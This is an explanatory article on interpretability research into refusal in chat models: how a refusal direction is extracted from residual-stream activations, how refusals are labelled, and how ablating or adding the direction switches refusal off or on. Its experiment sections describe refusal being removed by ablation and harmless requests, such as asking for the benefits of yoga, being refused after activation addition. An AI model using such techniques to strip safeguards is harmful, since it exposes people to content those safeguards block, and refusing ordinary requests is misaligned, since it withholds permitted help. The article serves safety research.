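# Refusal in the residual stream of chat models: how it is detected and how deep it goes

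## The residual stream, refusal, and what "superficial" can mean

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer people in conversation. In the first of two broad training stages, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then uses example conversations, ratings of answers and safety data to turn the base model into an assistant that helps with most requests and declines those its developer considers harmful, a behavior researchers call refusal. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

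Researchers also look for refusal inside the model by comparing its internal activations on requests it refuses and requests it answers, searching for a signal that accounts for the difference. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call such a signal a "refusal direction" in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and much later work starts from their method. Researchers disagree about how deep the signal goes. Refusal may be a shallow control that post-training added to a model that otherwise works as before, or it may depend on how the model represents harm. The disagreement is partly due to the word "superficial", which is used for at least four separate claims.

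### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. The models Arditi and colleagues studied have between 18 and 80 layers.

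Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings information from earlier token positions into the current one, and it is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, the layer's update is

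$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention can draw on positions up to and including $i$, never on later ones. (The formula leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector before a block uses it.)

This running vector is the residual stream. Since every step is an addition, the vector at any depth equals the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a "communication channel" because it does no processing itself, and layers affect one another by adding to it and reading from it. Information that one block adds stays there unless a later block deletes it, in effect by adding its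 negative.

Both properties matter for refusal. A researcher can split the total into the contributions of single blocks and check which ones supply the signal. Layer 13 doesn't have to recompute a signal that appears at layer 12, though later blocks may cancel it or leave it unused.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. The model emits one token, appends it to the text and runs again. So an ordinary refusal, however the model computes it, has to appear as a high probability on some opening token, such as the "I" of "I cannot".

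### The chat template and the decision position

Before a request reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a chat template, which adds a marker for the user's turn before the request and a short fixed string after it. This string closes the user's turn and opens the assistant's. Arditi and colleagues call its tokens the post-instruction tokens. The string varies between model families. Llama 2 uses little more than a closing instruction marker. Llama 3 uses an end-of-turn marker, then the word "assistant" between two header markers, then a blank line.

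The last of these tokens is at the decision position, where the model outputs a probability distribution over the first token of the answer. The position is called this only because the answer starts next, and the model may have computed everything that matters for the refusal several positions earlier.

The decision position is convenient to study because attention there can reach the whole request, and the model has not yet written any of its answer. The template's tokens are also the same in every prompt, so two prompts that differ only in the request start with the same vector at that position. Any difference there at a later layer must have come from the request through attention.

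Papers differ in which token they measure at. Arditi and colleagues collect activations at every post-instruction position and then pick one for each model, anywhere from the last to the fifth from last. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, always use the last. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compare the last token of the request with the last token of the template. Both positions can attend to the full request, but only the template's last token comes directly before the answer. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measures harm and refusal at the same two positions.

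Reasoning models complicate this because they write out their reasoning before the visible answer, so the end of the prompt may be thousands of tokens from the start of the answer. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) measures immediately before the first visible answer token, which in these models comes after the reasoning.

### Directions, projection and cosine similarity

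An activation here is the vector in the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A direction is a vector $\hat{r}$ of length one with the same number of entries. The projection of an activation $x$ on $\hat{r}$ is the dot product $\hat{r}\cdot x$, which measures how far $x$ extends along $\hat{r}$.

As a two-dimensional example, if $\hat{r} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $x = (2,\ 1)$, the projection of $x$ on $\hat{r}$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. Subtracting $2\hat{r}$ from $x$ leaves $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, whose projection on $\hat{r}$ is zero. Directional ablation performs this subtraction while the model runs, whereas activation addition adds a chosen vector.

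Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\cos(x, r) = \frac{x \cdot r}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

In the example the cosine is about 0.89. It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores length, so it is useful for comparing two directions, such as one for refusal and one for harmfulness. In a space of $d$ dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.016 when $d$ is 4,096. A cosine of 0.15 is therefore far above chance, even though one direction then accounts for only about 2% of the other's squared length. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in such spaces, so a cosine near zero is weak evidence that a model has a special way of keeping two concepts apart.

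A single direction is usually thought to be meaningful because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one activation as having a coordinate along thousands of directions at once, so it can carry many features together. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has known counterexamples, such as some models' arrangement of the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular feature is a direction. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a specific model, location in the model, definition of the feature and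 dataset. A refusal direction found in one layer of one model with one collection of harmful prompts therefore needs new evidence in any other setting.

Researchers usually compute the refusal direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones. This subtraction doesn't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues note that their term "refusal direction" describes what the direction does under intervention, and that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name.

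### Linear probes and the logit lens

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that the prompt is harmful. Researchers train it on activations with known labels. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the information is present in an easily readable form, but later layers may not use it.

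The logit lens applies the network's final output step directly to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to see which tokens already score highest. Weng and colleagues adapt this to refusal by comparing the scores of a set of refusal tokens with those of a set of compliance tokens. The lens works badly on some models. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it yields nothing interpretable before layer 21, so the absence of refusal tokens in an early layer may be a failure of the lens.

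### Four meanings of "superficial"

The word "superficial" comes from a wider debate about the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to answer in. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that the hypothesis has lacked a precise definition, and that its supporters have argued from different facts: how few training examples a model needs, how few parameters have to change, and how much a prompt can do alone. These facts all concern how easily a model can be adapted. They don't settle how refusal works once a model has learned it, because a behaviour that is easy to instil could still draw on much of what the model already knows. When people describe how refusal works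 as superficial, they can mean four things.

Refusal may affect only the first few tokens of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow safety alignment, and calls a model deeply aligned if it can recover even after its answer has begun harmfully. A refusal can be shallow in this sense and still be fully connected to the model's recognition of harm. For example, a model might correctly classify a request for burglary instructions as harmful and therefore put nearly all its probability on "I cannot", but continue just as the base model would if the first sentence of a compliant answer were already there.

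Refusal may depend on one direction, a few separate directions, or a cone of directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) looks for cones, in which every mix of a few basis directions with non-negative weights controls refusal. Even if refusal depends on a single direction, the mechanism behind it may be elaborate. A large building can have hundreds of smoke detectors wired to one bell, and cutting the bell's wire silences the alarm without showing how well the detectors work. A model could similarly have separate computations for fraud, weapons and self-harm, spread over dozens of blocks, that all add to the same direction.

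Refusal may also come from a small part of the network. Siu and colleagues make this testable by searching for a subset of attention and MLP blocks where intervening on only their outputs has the same effect as intervening on the whole stream. The numbers of blocks and directions need not both be small. For example, three late MLP blocks could write five unrelated refusal directions, one for each kind of request. "Small" also has no natural cut-off, so giving the percentage of blocks is more informative than calling the subset small.

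The last claim is that refusal makes little use of what the model recognises about harm. Weng and colleagues distinguish recognition, where a block's output carries information that separates harmful from harmless requests, from refusal writing, where adding this output moves the stream towards refusal. A model might write refusal on some other basis, such as whether the word "kill" appears, and so refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a stalled process. Such a rule would not depend on harm, even if it involved most of the network and several directions and triggered refusal again halfway through an answer.

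| Claim about refusal | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It affects only the first answer tokens | Beyond the first few answer tokens, the chat model's next-token probabilities stay close to the base model's, and it continues a harmful answer once one has begun | The model breaks off and refuses after a harmful opening |
| It depends on one or few directions | Removing one direction stops refusals across all kinds of request, and adding it produces refusals of harmless ones | Some refusals survive the removal, or other directions control refusal independently |
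| A small part of the network writes it | Intervening on a few blocks has the full effect, and intervening on all the others has almost none | The full effect requires most of the blocks |
| It is cut off from recognition of harm | Changing the harmfulness signal leaves refusals as they were, and refusals follow wording even where the harm differs | Changing the harmfulness signal changes whether the model refuses, and refusals follow the harm across rewordings |

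The bottom row is the easiest to misjudge. A low cosine between a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction doesn't show that the two are disconnected, because a block can take its input from one direction and write its output along another. An accurate harmfulness probe is also weak evidence of a connection, since the model may not use the information the probe detects. The better test is to change the harmfulness signal and then measure refusal. The researcher still has to rule out the possibility that the added harmfulness vector overlaps with the refusal direction and triggers refusal directly.

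## Comparing activations on refused and answered requests

Choosing which two sets of requests to compare is harder than doing the subtraction that gives a refusal direction, because the resulting vector includes every way the sets differ on average, whether or not it has to do with refusal.

### From two sets of requests to one vector

Most later work follows the recipe of Arditi and colleagues, which has four steps.

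1. Choose two sets of requests. Arditi and colleagues sampled 128 harmful ones from three public collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023) and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions such as "Describe two benefits of going to college". They kept another 32 of each kind for validation.
2. Wrap each request in the chat template and run the model on it. It doesn't need to write an answer.
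3. Record the activation at every layer and every post-instruction position.
4. At each layer and position, average over the harmful requests, average over the harmless ones, and subtract.

If $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation on prompt $t$ at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, the result is

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

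The difference-in-means vector is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean activation on harmless ones. It points from the harmless mean to the harmful mean, and its length is the distance between them. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share on average, such as the effect of the template's fixed tokens.

The recipe gives one vector per layer and token position. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, so there are 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues keep the one with the strongest effect on refusal on the validation prompts. They exclude candidates whose removal noticeably changes the model's output on harmless requests, and those from the last fifth of the layers, where a vector may do little more than raise the score of a word like "I".

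*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) instead picks the layer where the mean projections of the two groups are furthest apart. On the prompts used to compute the direction, this gap is the length of the difference-in-means vector. A large gap doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

The method has otherwise changed little. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies it to 450 prompts per class at the last prompt token, and *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* also uses sets of harmful and harmless prompts. The direction extracted depends on the token position, though. *HARC* (2026) uses one pair of sets, with 300 prompts in each, to extract a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction after it.

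### Deciding whether the model refused

Researchers also need to know which requests the model refused. The most accurate way is to generate each answer and judge it, but this is slow when there are many candidate vectors to compare. Arditi and colleagues therefore use a shortcut that needs only the probabilities for the first answer token. For each model family they list the tokens that usually open a refusal. For Gemma this is just "I", as in "I cannot", while for Qwen they also include "As", as in "As an AI". If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of these tokens and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ at the last prompt position, then

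$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t, \qquad \text{refusal metric} = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

The metric is zero when the refusal tokens hold half the probability. It is about 2.2 at a probability of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, so it still separates cases whose probabilities are all close to 1. Its weakness is that it depends on a single token, and a compliant answer can also start with "I". One of the Llama 3 answers that Arditi and colleagues print begins "I'm happy to help!"

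For complete answers, Arditi and colleagues use phrase matching, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method can miss refusals and can also count answers that comply as refusals. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one model explained that the Earth is round without using any of the phrases. Another model said it could not help with an illegal activity and then outlined the activity anyway. Because of such errors, they add a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

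Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured how often phrase matching is wrong. Three of them labelled a model's responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that resemble them. On the 401 responses where all three agreed, phrase matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, did so 96.3% of the time. When the majority label was used for all 450 responses, WildGuard's agreement fell to 89.5%. Many of the disputed responses ask for clarification or help only in part, so part of the problem is that the boundary between refusing and answering is unclear.

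Some researchers use finer labels. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts usable harmful help as compliance, no matter how many warnings or apologies come with it, and counts an answer that collapses into repetition as neither compliance nor refusal. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) separate explicit refusals from deferrals, in which the model only refers the person elsewhere, and from generic non-engagement.

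Random labelling errors do limited damage to a difference in means. If a tenth of the refused pool and a tenth of the answered pool are mislabelled at random, the vector shrinks by a fifth but still points the same way. Systematic errors are worse. If phrase matching labels every apologetic answer as a refusal, the vector will partly represent apology.

### Four pools and what their differences contain

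A more basic problem with the usual contrast is that chat models refuse nearly all the harmful requests in these collections and answer nearly all the harmless ones. A direction computed from the two sets may therefore represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues make harm and refusal overlap even more in the validation and test sets by using the refusal metric to drop harmful requests that the model would probably answer and harmless ones that it would probably refuse.

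Joad and colleagues sort requests into four pools, based on both what the user asked and what the model did. The table adds an example with invented numbers, in which the residual stream has only two coordinates. The first rises with harm and the second with refusal.

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Harmful-refused: mean (3, 4) | Harmful-answered: mean (3, 0) |
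| Benign request | Benign-refused: mean (0, 4) | Benign-answered: mean (0, 0) |

The usual contrast is harmful-refused minus benign-answered, or $(3,4) - (0,0) = (3,4)$. A contrast that holds harm fixed is harmful-refused minus harmful-answered, or $(3,4) - (3,0) = (0,4)$, which contains only refusal. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{3 \times 0 + 4 \times 4}{5 \times 4} = 0.8$$

Harm accounts for 36% of the usual vector's squared length, even though the vector's cosine with the refusal direction is 0.8, which is high for a space of thousands of dimensions. This mixture matters if someone uses the vector to detect refusals. Scaled to length one, the vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, with the harm coordinate first and the refusal coordinate second. The average harmful request that the model answers has a projection of 1.8 on it, although its refusal coordinate is zero. The average benign request that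 the model refuses has a projection of 3.2.

Harmful-refused minus benign-refused gives $(3,0)$, which isolates harm because all the requests in both groups are refused. Benign-refused minus benign-answered gives $(0,4)$ again, without using any harmful requests.

In Gemma 2 9B, the choice of contrast changes the direction more than it does in the constructed example. Joad and colleagues use the usual contrast for their main directions, but they also computed the others in this model at layer 20 and the second-to-last prompt token. The cosine between the usual and harm-fixed directions was roughly 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the datasets. Sampling noise explains little of this difference, since repeated estimates had a cosine of 0.92 with one another for the usual contrast and 0.86 for the harm-fixed contrast.

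The benign contrast differed even more. Its cosine with the usual direction was only about 0.10, compared with the 0.8 expected from the constructed example. Harm and refusal evidently don't just add up along two fixed coordinates in Gemma, and the model can represent refusing a benign request quite differently from refusing a harmful one.

### The shortage of harmful requests that models answer

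The harm-fixed contrast looks like the better choice, but it needs harmful requests that the model answers, and a well-trained model answers few. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching themes. Their refusal rates imply these pool sizes:

| Model | Harmful, refused | Harmful, not refused | Benign, refused | Benign, not refused |
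|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 8 | 10 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 8 | 11 | 89 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 5 | 16 | 84 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 62 | 1 | 99 |

Noise in the direction depends mostly on the smaller pool. If $V$ is the total variance of activations within a pool, and the pools have $n_1$ and $n_2$ prompts, the expected squared error of the difference between their means is about $V/n_1 + V/n_2$. With 128 prompts in each pool, this is $0.016V$. With Llama's 92 and 8, it is $0.136V$, nearly nine times as much. At Llama's rate, a researcher would need about 1,600 harmful requests to collect 128 that the model doesn't refuse.

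Collecting more examples doesn't make the two pools comparable, because the model's refusals determine which requests go into each. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that models complied with 21% of requests overall, from 8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38% for Qwen3 32B with reasoning on. The rate also depended heavily on the topic. Models declined 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice. If the dataset had equal numbers of both, the answered pool would contain about ten requests for advice for every one about violence, and a direction meant to hold harm fixed would partly separate violence from advice.

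Wording can have the same effect. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that grammatical form alone shifts refusal rates, and that the forms that led to the most refusals of harmful requests also did so for benign ones. Some answered requests may also not be very harmful. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* reviewed 390 requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and judged only 296 clearly harmful. The rest were dual-use, merely against a policy, or harmless.

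Even with better labels, the harm-fixed contrast holds constant only how harmful annotators judge a request to be, and the model may represent its harmfulness differently. If the model answers some requests because it represents them as mild, subtracting harmful-answered activations from harmful-refused ones still leaves a difference in represented harm. Controlling for that difference would require measuring the model's representation of harm separately.

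A few studies have compared refused with answered requests despite the shortage of examples. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, estimate two directions at the decision position. The first contrasts harmful with benign requests, and the second contrasts refusals with compliance on harmful requests only. They do this for ordinary conversation and for tool calls, where models refuse less often, and omit the second direction when a model has too few examples of either outcome. In conversation, gpt-oss-20b refused 99.8% of the harmful requests, so there were almost no answered ones to average. Omitting the direction is better than estimating it from a few prompts, but the cleaner second contrast therefore tends to be missing for the models that refuse most reliably.

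Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, build their direction from refused and non-refused prompts in BeaverTails, a safety dataset. They sort the prompts only by whether the model refused, so the refused prompts may well be more harmful too. For the hazardous-knowledge questions they then study, they use refusal frequency rather than a single yes-or-no label. They sample ten answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B and group the questions into those the model never refused, refused one to five times, or refused more than five times.

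One model, Qwen3 8B, refused so rarely over eight samples per question that the questions could only be split into refused and never refused. The comparison with the refusal direction rested on 67 refused questions, and the paper calls the Qwen result suggestive.

Repeated sampling can't fill a missing pool of refused or answered requests. If a model refuses a question on five runs and answers it on five, the activation at the decision position is the same in all ten, because the prompt is the same and randomness enters only when the model picks a token. The prompt therefore belongs to neither pool. Its activation corresponds to a probability of refusing, which can be estimated from the fraction of runs that end in refusal.

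### Matched requests and held-out topics

Writing the requests in pairs can reduce differences in topic and wording. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses shared templates such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" and swaps a sensitive target for a harmless one, so subtracting the activations cancels most of the effect of the shared wording. These pairs control for topic but not for harm, because one request is harmful and the other is benign. The dataset also includes questions that a model should decline because it can't know the answer, each with an answerable counterpart. Neither question in these pairs is harmful, so the difference in activations can reflect declining without also reflecting harm.

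*On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) found, in a single model, that directions from topic-matched requests contained less topic information but had almost no effect on refusal. If this holds in other models, some of the effect of ordinary refusal directions may come from what matching removes.

Another control is to leave a topic out of the extraction prompts and then test on it. Goel and colleagues wanted to know whether models use the same direction to refuse disclosures of suicidal thoughts as they use to refuse harmful requests. They excluded every instruction about suicide or self-harm from both sets before computing the direction at the final prompt token. If the direction still predicts refusals of such disclosures, vocabulary about suicide in the extraction prompts can't be the reason.

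Rodríguez and colleagues hold out individual requests instead. They divide the requests into five groups and score each group with a direction fitted on the other four. All versions of a request stay in the same group, so a direction is never scored on a reworded copy of a request used to fit it. When they need a direction that doesn't depend on the format, they first subtract each format's mean activation, which removes the average difference between conversation and tool calls.

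### Reliability, chance and very large coordinates

Split-half reliability measures how much a direction depends on the particular prompts used. A researcher splits the data in half at random, computes a direction from each half and compares the two. Joad and colleagues ran a variant of this test. They computed a direction from the usual contrast, using 11,872 harmful prompts that were refused and 8,048 benign prompts that were answered, then recomputed it 100 times from 32 prompts of each kind. The recomputed directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, and the lowest was 0.90. So 32 prompts of each kind are enough to get nearly the same direction, at least for this contrast in this model.

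Agreement between directions from two halves of a dataset doesn't show that they measure only refusal, because both halves share the same confounds. If a direction is 36% harm, it will be 36% harm in both halves. Changing the source of the prompts is a harder test, and directions from the same training data had a mean cosine of only 0.70 with a direction built from XSTest.

Shuffling the labels shows how much of a result could arise by chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task for linear probes, in which the probe learns random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may succeed because it is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels.

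Difference-in-means has no such flexibility, but it can still produce a vector that separates the groups a little by chance. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) therefore compares difference-in-means directions with two controls, directions from randomised labels and random directions, and scales each comparison by that control's spread. The scaling matters because a difference between shuffled groups tends to lie where activations vary most, while a random direction does not, so a raw score that is typical of one control may be unusual for the other.

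Passing the shuffled-label test doesn't rule out confounds either, because shuffling destroys the link with topic and wording along with the link with refusal. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which isn't about refusal, checks for confounds by training a classifier on short runs of characters from the text, without the model's activations. If such a classifier succeeded in a refusal study, the spelling of the prompts would be enough to tell the two sets apart, which is quite likely when one set asks for malware and the other for a Memorial Day speech.

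The last problem is that a few coordinates of the residual stream can be far larger than all the others. If such a coordinate is the same on every prompt, the subtraction removes it. But suppose, with invented numbers, that one coordinate averages 1,000 on harmful prompts and 990 on harmless ones for a reason unrelated to refusal, while 100 others each differ by 0.5 because of refusal. The one coordinate adds 100 to the squared length of the difference, and the other 100 together add only 25. Goel and colleagues guard against this by masking the five coordinates with the largest mean absolute activation at each layer, both when they compute the direction and when they project onto it. They don't change the activations in the model itself. Masking would also discard any refusal signal in those five coordinates, so the direction is worth computing both with and without the mask.

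## Testing whether the direction causes refusal

A direction can separate refused requests from answered ones almost perfectly and still have no effect on whether the model refuses. To test whether a direction causes refusal, researchers change the activations along it while the model runs and check whether the answers change.

### Detecting a property and changing it

Models carry information they fail to use. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors in medical answers, cites tool-calling agents in which a probe scored 99% on a standard measure of detection while the model still failed to act. The same paper lists refusal among the behaviours that researchers have changed by intervening on a direction. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading a property from the activations and then intervening on it is a stricter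 test than either step alone.

Even when a model uses a property, the best direction for detecting it may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose that harm adds 1 to one coordinate of an activation, and that prompt length shifts this coordinate and a second one by equal amounts. If harmful and harmless prompts are equally long on average, the difference in means is $(1, 0)$. The best detector is $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the effect of length. But moving an activation along $(1, -1)$ also changes the second coordinate, which harm does not affect.

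In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested in three chat models whether the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best for changing behaviour. They built a range of directions, from a detector that corrects for variation within each class to the plain difference in means, and compared them at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In all three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for changing behaviour was closer to the difference in means than the best detector was. This gap appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They didn't test refusal, but their result is a reason to intervene with a difference-in-means vector rather than a trained probe.

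### Removing a direction and adding it

The two standard interventions are removing the direction and adding it. If the model needs the direction to refuse, removing it should stop refusals of harmful requests. If the direction is enough to produce refusal, adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

Directional ablation subtracts an activation's projection on the direction. With $\hat{r} = r/\lVert r\rVert$,

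$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot x)$$

Arditi and colleagues remove the direction from the residual stream at every token position and twice in every layer, once at the layer's input and once between the attention and MLP blocks. If they removed it at only one layer, a later block could write it back.

Activation addition adds the whole difference-in-means vector, at its original length:

$$x^{(l)\prime} = x^{(l)} + r^{(l)}$$

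They do this at every token position too, but only at the layer where they extracted the vector.

The constructed example from the previous section shows what these tests can miss. Its first coordinate rises with harm and its second with refusal. The usual contrast gave the direction $(3,4)$, which mixes the two, and the contrast that holds harm fixed gave $(0,4)$. Ablating each one changes the four group means as follows:

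| Group | Before | After ablating (3, 4) | After ablating (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Harmful, answered | (3, 0) | (1.92, −1.44) | (3, 0) |
| Benign, refused | (0, 4) | (−1.92, 1.44) | (0, 0) |
| Benign, answered | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both ablations reduce the refusal coordinate of the harmful-refused group from 4 to 0. If the model refuses according to that coordinate, it stops refusing in both cases, so a researcher who measures only refusals can't tell the two directions apart. But ablating $(0,4)$ leaves the harm coordinate at 3, so a probe could still read it. Ablating $(3,4)$ moves the harmful-refused mean onto the benign-answered mean, which reduces the harm coordinate to 0 as well. The model might then be answering because it no longer represents the request as harmful.

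Adding the direction has the same ambiguity. Adding $(3,4)$ to the mean for benign requests that the model answered gives the mean for harmful requests that it refused, so the addition gives a benign request both the harm component and the refusal component.

### The test on thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues first proposed in a 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, that many different harmful requests activate one intermediate feature, and that the model refuses once this feature is in the residual stream. Such a bottleneck would explain why removing the feature stops refusal and why injecting it causes refusal.

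The full study tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers kept the candidate whose ablation gave the lowest average refusal metric on the harmful validation requests, after the exclusions described in the previous section. Ablation could change next-token probabilities on harmless requests by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of at most 0.1. Adding the vector also had to bring the average refusal metric on harmless requests above zero.

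They then tested the chosen direction on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark covering ten kinds of harm, and on 100 harmless requests from Alpaca. None of these requests appeared in the extraction or validation sets. For the harmful requests, they reported a refusal score, based on phrase matching, and a safety score, which is the share of answers that Llama Guard 2 classifies as safe.

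Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Ablation reduced both the refusal score and the safety score across the 13 models. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. With 100 requests, the standard error of each score is at most five percentage points, so these drops are too large to be due to chance. The two scores differ after ablation partly because an answer can comply without being harmful. For example, when asked for a bomb-making tutorial, Gemma 7B under ablation gave a harmless recipe of baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, similar to that of a bath bomb.

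Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". It also declined to list present continuous verbs, saying this would be illegal and unethical. These answers could mean that the vector makes the model treat the request as harmful, or that it triggers a stock refusal and the model then fills in a reason.

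The strength of this effect varied a lot between models. On the validation requests, adding the vector gave an average refusal metric of 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, which corresponds to a refusal probability above 99.9%. In Llama 3 70B the average was only 0.13, or about 53%, just over the threshold for selection. Ablation gave more consistent results. Its weakest validation result, in Qwen 72B, was a metric of −4.2, or a refusal probability of about 1.4%.

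### Side effects

An intervention could stop refusals by damaging the model, so Arditi and colleagues also measured general ability with the direction removed. Scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than 1% on average, in most cases too little to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 48.1% to 41.8%. Yi 34B also had small but statistically significant drops on two benchmarks.

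Ablation does not work simply by stopping the model from producing the words of a refusal. After the researchers removed the direction, Llama 3 8B still said "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when they asked it to.

Accuracy did fall on a sixth benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. It dropped in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 percentage points. The questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which Arditi and colleagues consider close to the subjects models refuse to discuss. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unmodified Llama 3 8B's answer rejected the premise. With the direction removed, its answer acknowledged that there was no definitive proof but offered national security and public panic as possible reasons for secrecy.

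Declining a harmful request and disputing a false premise are different behaviours, but both involve not going along with the user. The consistent drop suggests that the direction also contributes to disputing false premises, at least on sensitive topics. The drop could instead come from other information that happens to share the direction. Either way, the ablation removes more than the name "refusal direction" implies.

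### Llama 2 and its system prompt

A system prompt is a general instruction that comes before the conversation. Llama 2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's says only that the model is a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues tested whether the system prompt affects the result on 159 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. They used a classifier to decide whether the model had complied.

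Without a system prompt, removing the direction led the three Llama 2 models to comply with 61% to 80% of the requests. With the default system prompt, the 7B model complied with only 22.6%, the 13B model with 6.9% and the 70B model with 4.4%. Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of requests with its own system prompt and 74.8% without it.

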